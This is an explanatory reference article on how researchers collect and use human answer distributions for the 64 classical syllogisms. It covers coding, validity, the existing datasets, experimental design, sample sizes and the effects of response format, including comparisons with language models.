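# Human answer distributions for syllogisms: how they are collected and used as benchmarks

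## Syllogisms, the nine possible answers and what an answer distribution is

In the psychology of reasoning, a syllogism is a pair of premises that share a term, together with the question of what, if anything, follows about the other two terms. One such pair is "No artists are bakers" and "All bakers are chemists." There are 64 kinds of pair, and since the 1970s researchers have given all 64 to groups of people and recorded every conclusion they drew, including the wrong ones. Psychologists test theories of reasoning against these records. More recently, computer scientists have begun to use them to measure how closely language models' reasoning resembles people's.

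Most people who read the premises about artists, bakers and chemists conclude that no artists are chemists. This does not follow, because an artist who is not a baker can still be a chemist. The valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, since the bakers are chemists but not artists. In *Theories of the Syllogism*, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) pooled six experiments, in which 71% of answers to this problem were the invalid "no" conclusion and 3% were the valid one.

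Marking answers only as right or wrong would give a score of 3% correct, the same score as if everybody else had guessed at random. In fact, most people made the same mistake, and a theory of reasoning ought to predict it. *AI Mental Models* (Anthony, 2026) makes the general point that the 64 problems offer a stronger target than a correct-or-incorrect label because people spread their answers over several conclusions.

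### The 64 problems and the nine answers

Every premise takes one of four forms, which logicians call moods and label with vowels:

- A: All A are B.
- I: Some A are B.
- E: No A are B.
- O: Some A are not B.

The letter A is the name of both a mood and a term. B is always the middle term, which appears in both premises. A and C are the end terms, and the conclusion has to connect them.

The terms can also stand in different orders within the premises. Each order is a figure:

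| Figure | First premise | Second premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B | B–C |
| 2 | B–A | C–B |
| 3 | A–B | C–B |
| 4 | B–A | B–C |

Each of the two premises can have any of four moods, and there are four figures, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 problems. A problem's code gives the two moods and then the figure. The opening example, "No A are B, all B are C", is EA1 because it has an E premise followed by an A premise, in figure 1.

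A conclusion can take any of the four moods and run from A to C or from C to A, which gives eight possible conclusions. Each has a code for its mood and direction, so Eac is "No A are C" and Oca is "Some C are not A". The ninth answer is that nothing follows, which papers usually abbreviate as NVC, for "no valid conclusion". "No A are C" is logically equivalent to "No C are A", and "Some A are C" to "Some C are A". Researchers still count them separately because people tend to prefer one direction or the other depending on the figure.

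Medieval logicians allowed only conclusions that run from C to A, which gave 64 × 4 = 256 syllogisms. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird think psychologists should drop that restriction, and they give a convincing example. Given "All A are B, all B are C", people spontaneously answer "All A are C", but under the medieval rule the only correct answer is the roundabout "Some C are A". Allowing both directions gives 64 × 8 = 512 combinations of premises and conclusion.

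Sources number the figures differently, so the same code can refer to different problems. *The Probability Heuristics Model of Syllogistic Reasoning* (Chater and Oaksford, 1999) uses the traditional numbering, in which figures 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to 2, 3, 4 and 1 in the table above. Its AE1 is therefore AE2 here. In the pooled data, 87% of answers to AE1 were correct but only 1% of answers to AE2 were, so a reader who confuses the codes can mistake one of the easiest problems for the hardest. Chater and Oaksford found an error of this kind in a 1993 book by Evans, Newstead and Byrne. When combining sources, it is safer to match problems by their written-out premises than by their codes.

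### Checking whether a conclusion is valid

A conclusion is valid if it is true in every possible situation in which both premises are true. A single counterexample, meaning a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, shows that it is invalid.

Suppose that in EA1 there is at least one baker. That baker is a chemist, because all bakers are chemists, and is not an artist, because no artists are bakers. So there is always a chemist who is not an artist, and Oca is valid. Eac, "no artists are chemists", is not valid. It is false in a situation with only two people, a baker who is a chemist but not an artist and an artist who is a chemist but not a baker, even though both premises are true there.

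Showing that nothing follows takes more work, because all eight conclusions have to be ruled out. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird use AI1, "All A are B, some B are C", to illustrate how a counterexample rules out the tempting answer "Some A are C". If there are only two individuals, one who is A and B but not C and another who is B and C but not A, the premises hold but no A is a C. All four affirmative conclusions (Aac, Aca, Iac and Ica) are therefore false. If there is instead a single individual who is A, B and C, the premises still hold and all four negative conclusions are false. No conclusion is true in both cases, so "nothing follows" is the correct answer.

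A computer can check an entire answer key this way. An individual with at least one of the three properties belongs to one of seven kinds (A only, A and B, all three, and so on), and the truth of every premise and conclusion depends only on which kinds have members, so there are 2⁷ = 128 situations to check. If there must be at least one A, one B and one C, 109 remain.

### Why 27 problems have a valid conclusion, or 22

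Assuming that As, Bs and Cs exist, 27 of the 64 problems have at least one valid conclusion and 37 have none. Most of those 37 are quick to identify.

Two negative premises (EE, EO, OE or OO) only separate A and C from B, wholly or partly, so A and C may or may not overlap. Each of these four pairs has four figures, so 16 problems have no valid conclusion. Another 12 (II, IO and OI) have none because both premises begin with "some" and may be about different individuals. Of the remaining 36 problems, nine have no valid conclusion for subtler reasons. In seven of them (AA3, AI1, AI3, AO1, IA2, IA3 and OA2), neither premise covers every B. For example, if all artists are bakers and all chemists are bakers, the artists and the chemists may be different bakers. The last two, AO2 and OA1, are the same problem with the premises swapped and the end terms renamed: all bakers are artists, and some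 chemists are not bakers. Those chemists may all be artists, or none of them may be.

The 27 survivors have these valid conclusions:

| Problems | Valid if As, Bs and Cs exist | Valid without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AA1 | Aac, Iac, Ica | Aac |
| AA2 | Aca, Iac, Ica | Aca |
| AA4 | Iac, Ica | none |
| AE1, AE3, EA2, EA3 | Eac, Eca, Oac, Oca | Eac, Eca |
| AE2, AE4 | Oac | none |
| EA1, EA4 | Oca | none |
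| AI2, AI4, IA1, IA4 | Iac, Ica | Iac, Ica |
| AO4, OA3, IE1, IE2, IE3, IE4 | Oac | Oac |
| AO3, OA4, EI1, EI2, EI3, EI4 | Oca | Oca |

The right-hand column needs explaining because Aristotle and modern logic interpret "all" differently. Aristotle took "All bakers are chemists" to presuppose that there are bakers. In modern logic, it means only that no baker fails to be a chemist, which is true if there are no bakers. Everyday speech uses both interpretations. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird point out that "All deserters will be shot" can be true of an army without deserters.

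Suppose there are no bakers and every chemist is an artist. On the modern reading, both premises of EA1 are then true, but "Some chemists are not artists" is false. That conclusion is therefore no longer valid, and the right answer to EA1 becomes "nothing follows".

The same thing happens wherever two universal premises (A or E) have only "some" conclusions. A "some" conclusion asserts that an individual exists, which two universal premises do not imply on the modern reading. Eleven of the 27 problems have two universal premises. Six of these also have a universal conclusion, which remains valid. The other five, AA4, AE2, AE4, EA1 and EA4, have no valid conclusion left, because their "some" conclusions depended on there being at least one B. The remaining 16 problems each have a "some" premise, which asserts that an individual exists, so they still have valid conclusions. This gives 6 + 16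 = 22 problems with a valid conclusion. Chater and Oaksford also count 22 in standard logic, and five more with Aristotle's assumption.

Other papers report 24 and 15 because they count valid combinations of premises and conclusion with the direction of the conclusion fixed. With both directions counted, the middle column of the table contains 48 valid combinations and the right-hand column 30. Every combination with an A-to-C conclusion has a C-to-A counterpart (swap the premises and exchange the names A and C), so fixing the direction halves both totals.

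Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, tested whether language models follow traditional or modern logic, using the nine forms that are valid only in traditional logic and the 15 that are valid in both. They gave each model syllogisms of all 24 forms in Chinese and English. OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted every instance of the 15 and rejected every instance of the nine, so it scored 100% against a modern key and 62.5%, or 15 out of 24, against a traditional one. The older GPT-4o scored between 93% and 97% on the traditional key and below 70% on the modern one. GPT-5's 62.5% comes from marking modern answers by traditional rules, not from bad reasoning.

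According to Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, many experimenters avoid the problem by telling participants that individuals of all the relevant sorts exist, or by writing "All the artists are beekeepers", where the definite article implies that some artists exist. This reference also assumes that such individuals exist, so it counts 27 problems as valid unless the text says otherwise.

### From individual answers to a distribution

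Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni (2026), in *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning*, offer a compact way to write all this down. Let X be the set of 64 problems and Y the set of nine answers. One person's performance on the whole task is then a function f from X to Y, which assigns one answer to each problem. If N people take part and person i has the function fᵢ, the answer distribution for problem x gives each answer y the share

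p(y | x) = (number of people with fᵢ(x) = y) / N.

The nine shares add up to 1 if every answer fits one of the nine categories. Together, the 64 distributions form the response table, which has 64 rows and nine columns.

In the pooled distribution for AA3, "All A are B, all C are B", 47% of responses are "All A are C" and 31% are the correct answer, "nothing follows", with the rest spread thinly over other conclusions. Accuracy on AA3 is therefore 31%. On AA1, where three conclusions are valid, accuracy is the sum of their shares. The distribution also shows how often people chose each conclusion, which can't be worked out from accuracy alone.

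A table of answer counts does not show who gave which answer. Suppose that on each of two problems, half the participants give the correct answer and half give the same wrong one. The table would be the same whether the same half was wrong both times or a different half was wrong each time. Studying individual reasoners therefore requires the original records of each person's answers.

### Why psychologists settled on this task

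The first experiments on deductive reasoning used syllogisms, but far from the full set. *Störring and Lindworsky* (Pfeifer and Schmid, 2025) describes work published in 1908 by the German psychologist Gustav Störring, who tested four students one at a time. Each sat behind a black cloth, looked through a tube at premises on a slip of paper, drew a conclusion and then reported how they had reached it. Some of the premises were about positions in space or time. Others were recognisably syllogistic, such as "All p belong to the genus a, all a belong to the genus d", which is AA1 in different words. Störring did not give everyone the same problems in the same order and did no statistical analysis. Eight years later, Johannes Lindworsky had 12 participants and 130 tasks, but he used only two of the traditional figures because he thought the others were too hard for his participants.

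None of this work could yield a distribution of answers over all the problems. Many later studies could not either, because they asked people to judge a given conclusion or choose one from a short list. The data researchers now use began with experiments in which people drew their own conclusions from all 64 pairs of premises. In 1978 Johnson-Laird and Steedman did this with 20 students at Teachers College, Columbia University, and asked what they could deduce "with absolute certainty". Störring had given his four participants a similar instruction.

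Khemlani and Johnson-Laird recall that syllogisms once seemed a good test of whether cognitive science was feasible. The set is small and closed, so an experimenter can cover all of it, and if psychologists could not explain reasoning here, they had little hope of explaining it anywhere else. Khemlani, in *Psychological Theories of Syllogistic Reasoning*, compares the syllogism to Mendel's pea plants, a manageable specimen of something much larger. It is doubtful whether 64 rather artificial problems can represent human rationality, but they have worked well for showing where theories fail. By 2012 there were 12 rival theories, which Khemlani and Johnson-Laird called "a small disaster", and none of the seven that they could test accounted adequately for the answers.

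The data are still used mainly to score theories, but they now have other uses. In *AI Mental Models*, Anthony trained a very small neural network on some rows of the 2012 table and had it predict the rest. The better of the network's two pathways reached a correlation of 0.82 with the human shares. Other researchers study individuals. The benchmark in *Uncovering the Data-Related Limits of Human Reasoning Research* (2020) requires a model to predict each answer given by 139 people. Simple recommender algorithms, like those that suggest films, did better on it than the psychological theories. Bombach and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 100 people who had solved all 64 problems twice, a week apart, and found that a person's pattern of answers is stable over that time.

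*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 models against 139 people. The best model got about 75% of the valid problems right, and people got roughly half. Accuracy is no longer much of an obstacle for language models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six of 14 models exceeded 95%, though on the somewhat different task of judging whether a given syllogism is valid. But high accuracy can make a model less like people. For example, a model that always gives the valid answer to EA1 agrees with only about 3% of the people who have tried that problem.

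## Choosing an existing dataset or running a new study

About 700 people have already worked through all 64 problems in studies whose results other researchers can use, so a new experiment is often unnecessary. The main collections are these:

| Year | People | Where | Response format | What is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 20, tested twice | Columbia University, US | Free response | Totals for each answer |
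| 1984 | 20 | University of Milan, Italy | Free response | Totals for each answer |
| 1995 | 20, aged 14 to 15 | High school in Florence, Italy | Free response | Totals for each answer |
| 1995 | 20 | University of Florence, Italy | Free response | Totals for each answer |
| 2001 | 56 | University of Florida, US | Free response | Totals for each answer |
| 2002 | 27 | Portugal | Answering while thinking aloud | Individual answers and transcripts, on the project's website |
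| 2016 | 139 | Online, Mechanical Turk | Single choice | Individual answers, with the CCOBRA software (as "Ragni2016") |
| 2021 | 100, tested twice | Laboratory in Germany | Free response, typed in a fixed form | Individual answers, on the Open Science Framework |
| 2023 | 100 | Online, Prolific | Multiple choice | Individual answers, on GitHub |
| 2024 | 50 asked what is possible, 49 asked what is likely | Online, Prolific | Multiple choice | Individual answers, on GitHub |
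| 2025 | 95 | Online, Prolific | Multiple choice | Individual answers, on GitHub |

Mechanical Turk and Prolific are websites that recruit and pay people to do tasks online. The Open Science Framework and GitHub are public repositories.

In 2012, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird pooled the data in the first five rows. They counted six experiments because the Columbia students took the test twice, about a week apart. The usual total of 156 participants (five groups of 20 and one of 56) therefore counts those 20 students twice, and only 136 different people took part.

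### Which dataset suits which purpose

The 2012 pool is the best choice for comparing a new theory with older ones, because seven theories already have published scores on it. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird print the pooled percentages. The University of Freiburg's *Challenge Specifications* page gives percentages and counts for separate experiments, and names the four articles that first reported them. Neither source shows which person gave which answer.

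Ragni2016 is better for predicting individuals. It comes with CCOBRA, an openly available program for testing models of reasoning against individual people's answers. In *Predictive Modeling of Individual Human Cognition*, Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2019) set aside one participant at a time, fitted their models to the other 138, and used them to predict the answers of the person left out. However, the dataset contains little besides the answers. *Uncovering the Data-Related Limits of Human Reasoning Research* points out that bored or tired participants answer inconsistently, and that researchers cannot tell from the answers alone whether a wide spread comes from such lapses or from people reasoning in different ways.

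The German study is the one to use for questions about change over time or personal traits. Dames, Klauer and Ragni (2021), in *The stability of syllogistic reasoning performance over time*, tested each participant twice and measured their working memory, personality and general cognitive ability.

Only the multiple-choice data show all the conclusions a person accepts. When someone gives a single conclusion, they may have rejected the others, accepted them but liked them less, or never thought of them. Brand and Ragni (2023), in *Effect of Response Format on Syllogistic Reasoning*, therefore had 100 people select every conclusion they thought followed. The format changes the answers somewhat, so these data can't directly replace Ragni2016.

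The 95-person study can help researchers check whether a pattern is specific to syllogisms. In *Using Cross-Domain Data to Predict Syllogistic Reasoning Behavior*, Brand and Ragni tested native English speakers over three sessions on syllogisms, "if–then" reasoning, spatial reasoning and several tests of memory and thinking style. People who did well on syllogisms also tended to do well on the spatial problems (a rank correlation of 0.49) and the "if–then" problems (0.34). Participants also marked each syllogism answer as confident or as an informed guess, which helps researchers account for lapses.

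Two collections have narrower uses. *Necessity, Possibility and Likelihood in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Brand, Todorovikj and Ragni, 2024) asked for possible conclusions in one experiment and likely ones in the other, so its data can show whether changing the question affects a model's answers as it affects people's. *Nexing Corpus*, by Leitão, Branco and colleagues, describes a Portuguese corpus of about 30 hours of transcribed speech from people reasoning aloud, along with their response times and confidence. The corpus is a good source of ideas about how people reach their answers, but its 27 participants are too few to estimate precisely what share of people give each answer.

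Some datasets that look suitable are not. In 1999 Evans and three colleagues published judgements from 120 people on all 64 problems, but as Brand and colleagues explain, the participants were split into four groups of 30. Two groups judged which conclusions were necessary and two judged which were possible. Within each pair, one group saw only A-to-C conclusions and the other only C-to-A. The published figures give the percentage who accepted each conclusion, which isn't enough to work out how often a person rejected all eight, so the ninth answer, "no valid conclusion", is missing. Hattori (2016), in *Model fitting data from syllogistic reasoning experiments*, covers 12 published experiments with 404 participants, but the dataset provides the predictions and fit of three probabilistic models, with the code.

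The newest human data in the table date from 2025. The 2026 analysis by Bombach and colleagues used existing answers. Larger collections of syllogisms have appeared recently for testing language models. Zang and colleagues generated 9,600 items from 200 sets of terms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* has 160 items, 76 valid and 84 invalid. Both collections give only the logically correct answers, so they can't be used to determine how people would answer, however many items they contain.

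### Recruiting and excluding participants

A new study makes sense when the existing data come from the wrong population, use the wrong language or wording, or include too few people. The German study is a good one to copy because Dames and colleagues describe their procedure in unusual detail.

The researchers recruited 114 native German speakers and excluded 14. Seven did not finish all the sessions. Five had a background in mathematics, computer science or philosophy with logic courses. The other two answered "nothing follows" to every problem, which the researchers took as a sign that these participants had misunderstood the task.

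An accuracy threshold would not have caught those last two. "Nothing follows" is correct for 37 of the 64 problems, so each of them would have scored 58%, well above the average of the participants who were kept. Checking for people who give the same answer throughout does catch them. Dames and colleagues also looked for anyone more than three standard deviations from the mean accuracy and found nobody. That check could not have excluded anyone, because with a mean of 50.1% and a standard deviation of 18.7 points, the limits were −6% and 106%.

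Excluding people with training in logic affects which population the data describe. The final 100 participants had an average age of 25, and 92% had the German school-leaving certificate that gives access to university. Most of the groups in the 2012 pool were also university students.

Average accuracy varies considerably between samples. The Columbia students answered 58% of syllogisms correctly at their first sitting and the German participants 50%, while Brand and Ragni report 41% for Ragni2016. These studies also differ in language, setting and response format, so recruitment may explain only part of the gap. A researcher who reports that a model is "more accurate than people" should identify the sample used for the comparison.

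### Instructions and materials

Participants have to know that the question is about what must be true, not what is plausible. In most experiments in the 2012 pool, researchers asked what "followed necessarily" from the premises. Dames and colleagues told people to assume the premises were true and to draw a conclusion only if it followed logically. They gave no hints about how to solve syllogisms.

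People answer differently when asked what is possible rather than what necessarily follows. Brand and colleagues compared their own participants, who were asked what was possible, with the 100 people from the 2023 study, who had to select what necessarily followed. Those asked about necessity declined to select any conclusion 23.3% of the time, compared with 12.6% for those asked about possibility. People should decline less often when asked about possibility, because almost any conclusion is possible, while "nothing follows" is often the correct answer to a question about necessity.

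The instructions should also say that there are some As, Bs and Cs. Otherwise, on the five problems whose validity depends on this, the researcher cannot tell a mistake from a modern reading of "all", under which "All A are B" is true even if there are no As. "Some" is also ambiguous, and one extra question can show how participants read it. In the Prolific studies, the researchers asked at the end whether "Some A are B" leaves open that all A are B, and most participants said it did not.

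Researchers usually choose professions and hobbies as content because people have few beliefs about how they go together. Dames and colleagues took the three terms of each problem from separate lists of occupations, sports and hobbies, so a participant might read about lawyers, boxers and guitarists. Using one term from each list keeps the premises believable, since a lawyer can be a boxer but is unlikely to also be a secretary. A computer picked a new combination for each problem and each participant, so an odd pairing affects one person's answer rather than a whole row of the response table.

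Nonsense words, which might seem even more neutral, are riskier with people than with language models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* uses terms such as "blargs" and "zimons" to test language models. For people, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird cite evidence that reasoning with nonsense syllables depends partly on how similar they sound, perhaps because people can remember such words only by repeating them.

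### Running the sessions

In the German study, participants first saw one example item to get used to the screen, then worked through the 64 problems without feedback. Feedback, even on practice items, would probably change the results. Dames and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who received feedback seemed to notice how often "nothing follows" is correct and became less reluctant to say it.

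Each participant saw the problems in a different random order, with a new order in the second session. The on-screen reminder of the permitted forms of answer also changed its order from problem to problem. Researchers should save the order along with the answers. No such record is available for the Columbia experiment (Ragni, Riesterer and colleagues, 2018, *Individuals become more logical without feedback*), so it is impossible to check how those students changed within a sitting.

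Answering 64 syllogisms in a row is tiring, so the German participants could take a break after the 16th and 48th problems and had to leave the room for a five-minute walk after the 32nd. The first session with syllogisms lasted 81 minutes on average and the second 69, including breaks, questionnaires and a further test. An earlier 42-minute session measured personal traits. Participants came back on the same weekday at about the same time so that the time of day would not affect the comparison.

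They earned €7.50 an hour, or about €24 for all three sessions. The researchers had told them that pay would depend on performance, but paid everyone by time. The deception may have kept people motivated, but some ethics committees would question it.

Participants typed their conclusions, and the program asked them to change any that did not fit the format, such as one that mentioned the middle term. This avoids the uninterpretable answers that make up a few percent of some rows in the 2012 pool. After the first set of problems, participants also reported how much they had guessed and how attentive and motivated they had been.

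Each participant sat alone in a soundproof room without pencil or paper. An online study cannot enforce these conditions or stop participants from pasting the problems into a chatbot. Ragni2016 is at least old enough that chatbot use is not a concern.

### How answers change during testing

Dames and colleagues found that people improved slightly from one week to the next, with nearly all the improvement on problems that have a valid conclusion:

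| Correct answers | First session | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 problems | 50.1% | 52.7% |
| 27 valid problems | 55.5% | 60.3% |
| 37 problems where nothing follows | 46.1% | 47.2% |

The small rise in the last row is not statistically significant. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between problems. It estimates overall scores of 52.7% for the first session and 58.2% for the second. The observed score for the second session also happens to be 52.7%, so that figure is ambiguous unless it is labelled as observed or estimated.

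Accuracy on valid problems rose as people worked through the first session. A week later, they started at about the level they had reached and stayed there. If accuracy rose steadily in the first session, that session's average is halfway between its starting and final levels. The full rise is then about twice the difference between the two sessions' averages, or roughly 10 percentage points from the first problem to the last.

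It is not clear that participants became more logical, because a growing preference for one kind of answer could explain part of the gain. By the second session they gave more "some are not" conclusions and fewer "nothing follows" answers, which made them right more often on EI1, IE2 and IE4 but wrong more often on EO1, OE2 and OE4. About half the participants said they had used some strategy, and those who did well on a test of abstract pattern reasoning did improve on problems where nothing follows.

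For the Columbia students, by contrast, Ragni and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 58% to 68%, that 19 of the 20 students improved, and that the gain was similar for valid and invalid problems. These students were told to be quick as well as accurate, while the German participants had no time pressure. I would give the German study more weight when estimating the size of the effect because it had five times as many participants, but its finding that only valid problems benefit needs confirmation from another large study.

 

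A response table built from whole sessions therefore mixes answers from beginners with answers from people who have already answered dozens of problems. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird write that such experiments "do not aim at a stationary target". With a fixed order, valid problems near the end would look easier than they are. Random order spreads the effect of practice across all the problems, because each comes early for some participants and late for others. But it does not remove the effect, and each row still describes people who are, on average, halfway through the session.

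This matters if the comparison is with someone who sees a single syllogism, or with a language model that gets each problem in a fresh conversation. Existing datasets have too few first encounters to provide the right distribution. Among 100 people with random orders, any given problem comes first for one or two, and falls within the first eight for 12 or 13. A new study could limit each person to eight problems, but it would then need 800 people to get 100 answers to each problem, and no one would answer all 64. An easier check is to split the German data after the 32nd problem and compare the two halves.

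### How many people are needed

If a share p of a population gives some answer, the share in a random sample of n people will typically miss it by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

If 50% of 20 people give an answer, the standard error of that share is √(0.25 / 20) = 0.112, or about 11 percentage points. With 139 people it is about 4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so with 20 people it runs from about 28% to 72%.

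| People | Standard error of a 50% share | Standard error of a 10% share | Chance that nobody gives an answer with a true share of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 6.7 points | 54% |
| 56 | 6.7 points | 4.0 points | 18% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 5% |
| 139 | 4.2 points | 2.5 points | 1% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | below 0.1% |

The last column matters for rare answers such as the valid conclusion to EA1, which accounts for 3% of answers to that syllogism in the 2012 pool. Ragni and colleagues report that none of the 20 Columbia students gave this conclusion at the first sitting and three did at the second. An estimate of how many people solve EA1 would therefore be 0% if based only on the first sitting and 15% if based only on the second.

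Small samples can also get the most common answer wrong. If the pooled shares for AA3 (47% "All A are C", 31% "nothing follows") are the true ones, "nothing follows" would be at least as common as "All A are C" in about one in four studies with 20 participants and about one in 50 studies with 139.

The main way to reduce this error is to test more people. Twenty participants produce 1,280 answers to the 64 problems, but each share is based on only 20 answers. Testing the same people again helps less than testing new ones, because a person's answers to the same problem tend to be alike. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes four times as many. To estimate a 50% share to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, a study would need about 385 people, nearly three times as many as the largest dataset in the table.

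## How the form of the question changes the answers

Testing more people reduces random error, but it can't remove differences that come from how participants have to answer. Someone who works out that some artists are chemists may also realise that some chemists are artists. If the experimenter accepts only one conclusion, the response table shows only the one the participant preferred, as if the other had never occurred to them.

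### Writing a conclusion or choosing one

In free response, people write or say whatever they think follows. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird consider this format less open to guessing than picking from a list, because people must construct the conclusion themselves. However, some answers fit none of the nine categories, including about 11% of the answers to AE1 in the 2012 pool. To compare the pool with other data, Brand and Ragni rescaled the remaining shares to add up to 100%, which raises the share of "No A are C" on AE1 from 78% to 88%. Rescaling does no harm if the lost answers were random slips, but if one group of reasoners produced most of them, the rescaled row misrepresents that group.

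Free response can also make people overlook "nothing follows". In *The Effect of response format on syllogistic reasoning*, Billman (2011) had participants either choose from a list of conclusions or produce their own. Those who chose from the list gave a wider variety of conclusions, answered "nothing follows" more often and had a weaker preference for A-to-C conclusions. In a second experiment, the people producing their own conclusions had a constant reminder that "nothing follows" was allowed. They then gave that answer much more often, and the two groups no longer differed in their preference for A-to-C conclusions. So at least part of the difference between the formats comes from how visible "nothing follows" is.

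Having people type an answer in one of the permitted forms is a compromise between free response and multiple choice. In the German study by Dames and colleagues, participants first saw only the premises and pressed the spacebar once they had decided on an answer. A text box then appeared, with the permitted forms listed below it. Participants therefore had to settle on a conclusion before they saw the list, although they presumably knew it by heart after a few problems. Since people have to replace any answer that breaks the format, the final entry may not be their first thought, so researchers should save the rejected entry too.

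In single choice, participants click one of the nine answers. This format is quick and works well online, and the responses need no coding. However, participants can check the listed conclusions instead of constructing their own, or click at random. Random clicking always produces a legal answer, which random typing seldom does.

All three formats record one conclusion per problem and don't show why the participant did not give the others. Multiple choice, in which people select every conclusion they think follows, also records the ones they accept but prefer less. It doesn't fully distinguish conclusions they reject from ones they never considered, because a participant may tick the first that looks right and move on. To be sure that someone has rejected a conclusion, a researcher has to ask about it directly. Asking about all eight conclusions for all 64 problems would take 512 judgements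 from each person.

### How much difference the format makes

Brand and Ragni's 100 Prolific participants saw one syllogism at a time, in random order, and clicked conclusions on or off before continuing. Anyone who thought nothing followed had to select that answer explicitly. The researchers compared the results with the free responses in the 2012 pool and the single choices of the 139 people in Ragni2016.

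The raw totals are not comparable. Suppose 50 people choose "nothing follows" and another 50 choose both "Some A are C" and "Some C are A". Each answer then has 50 selections out of 150, so "nothing follows" appears to have a share of one third, although half the participants chose it. Brand and Ragni correct for this by discounting: if a person selects k answers to a problem, each counts as 1/k. Writing Sᵢ for the set of answers that person i selects, the discounted share of answer y is

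p(y | x) = (1/N) × the sum of 1/|Sᵢ| over everyone whose set Sᵢ contains y.

In the example, "nothing follows" now has 50% and each "some" conclusion has 25%, so the shares add up to 100%, as they do in the other formats. But 50% of participants still accept "Some A are C", so its 25% share is no longer the proportion of people who accept it. That proportion is the undiscounted count divided by the number of participants.

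Brand and Ragni then compared the three response tables in three ways, including root mean squared error (RMSE) and agreement on the most common answer. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding shares. An RMSE of 0.06 means the shares typically differ by about 6 percentage points. Agreement is the percentage of syllogisms for which two tables have the same most common answer.

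The third measure, the Jaccard coefficient, compares sets. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird call an answer reliable if at least 16% of participants give it, significantly more than the one in nine expected from guessing. If A and B are the sets of reliable answers in two datasets, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The coefficient is therefore the number of answers reliable in both datasets divided by the number reliable in at least one.

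| Formats compared | Jaccard coefficient | RMSE | Agreement on the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free response and single choice | 0.78 | 0.06 | 97% |
| Single choice and multiple choice | 0.76 | 0.06 | 98% |
| Free response and multiple choice | 0.66 | 0.10 | 96% |

The last column shows little effect of format, but the first shows that a third of the answers that are reliable in either free response or multiple choice are not reliable in both. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that in one format 50% of people answer "Some A are C", 30% "nothing follows" and 10% "Some C are A", while in another the shares are 40%, 30% and 20%. The most common answer is the same, so agreement is perfect. The RMSE over the nine answers is only √((0.1² + 0.1²) / 9), or about 0.05, because seven of the nine shares are unchanged. But "Some C are A" is now above the 16% threshold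 for a reliable answer. The first format therefore has two reliable answers and the second has three, so the Jaccard coefficient is 2/3, or 0.67.

Brand and Ragni prefer the Jaccard coefficient because it ignores the many answers that hardly anyone gives. Its weakness is that it depends on a threshold, so a rise from 15% to 17% changes the coefficient, while a rise from 20% to 60% doesn't. It is best reported together with the RMSE.

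The figures for the most common answer may also overstate how closely the formats agree. No whole number of problems out of 64 rounds to 96%. This could be due to ties, or to counting agreement over all 576 cells of the table (64 problems times nine answers). In that case, a problem on which two formats disagree would produce only two mismatched cells out of nine, and 96% agreement would mean that the most common answer differed on about 11 or 12 of the 64 problems.

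Some of the difference between the tables is due to chance. If two groups of about 140 people came from the same population and answered in the same format, sampling error alone would give an RMSE of roughly 0.03. The values of 0.06 and 0.10 are clearly larger, but differences in recruitment and setting may explain some of the excess. Billman's experiment is better evidence that the format itself has an effect, because it varied the format within one study.

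### Accepting a conclusion and preferring it

The response format most affects the direction of the conclusion. People tend to give A-to-C conclusions in figure 1 and C-to-A conclusions in figure 2, which psychologists call the figural effect. Brand and Ragni measured it by subtracting the share of answers in the opposite direction from the share in the expected direction. The average difference was 0.42 in free response, 0.32 in single choice and 0.10 in multiple choice, though the last was still statistically significant.

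This makes sense if the figure mainly affects which of two acceptable conclusions people prefer. A participant who thinks both "Some A are C" and "Some C are A" follow must choose between them when only one answer is allowed, and the figure of the premises influences that choice. In multiple choice, the same participant can select both, which adds nothing to the difference.

However, selecting both directions is sometimes a logical error. On AA1 ("All A are B, all B are C"), the most common combination in the multiple-choice data was "All A are C" together with "All C are A", and the second does not follow. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird cite an experiment in which about a third of participants wrongly inferred "All B are A" from "All A are B", so some people may believe that both conclusions follow. Others may tick the reversed version without checking it, just because it is listed. The data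 can't distinguish these cases, so 0.10 may understate how strongly the figure affects people's reasoning.

### What participants mean by "some"

In logic, "All A are C" implies "Some A are C" as long as there are any As. A person who selects every conclusion that follows should therefore never choose "all" without "some". Yet Brand and Ragni's participants also selected "some" only 23.2% of the time when they selected "all", and "some are not" only 8.8% of the time when they selected "no".

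At the end of the study, 88% of participants said that "some" excludes "all", which is how people often use the word in conversation. A speaker who knows that all the guests have left would not normally say that some of them have, so the listener infers that some are still there. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people make such inferences because they expect speakers to be as informative as the situation requires. On this reading, "all" and "some" contradict each other, while "some" and "some are not" go together. The participants' answers were consistent with this reading. When they answered "some", they also answered "some are not" 58.3% of the time, and when they answered "some are not", they also answered "some" 61.7% of the time.

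Single-answer data could not have established this, because a participant who writes only "All A are C" may also accept "Some A are C" but consider it less informative. In multiple choice, they could have selected both.

It is less clear how far this reading explains people's errors. In *Linguistic barriers to logical reasoning*, Haida, Crnič and Grodzinsky note that earlier research identified such inferences as a major source of error, and propose a way to measure their impact. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird conclude from other studies that these inferences alone predict syllogistic answers poorly. They put more weight on people treating "All A are B" as if it also meant "All B are A".

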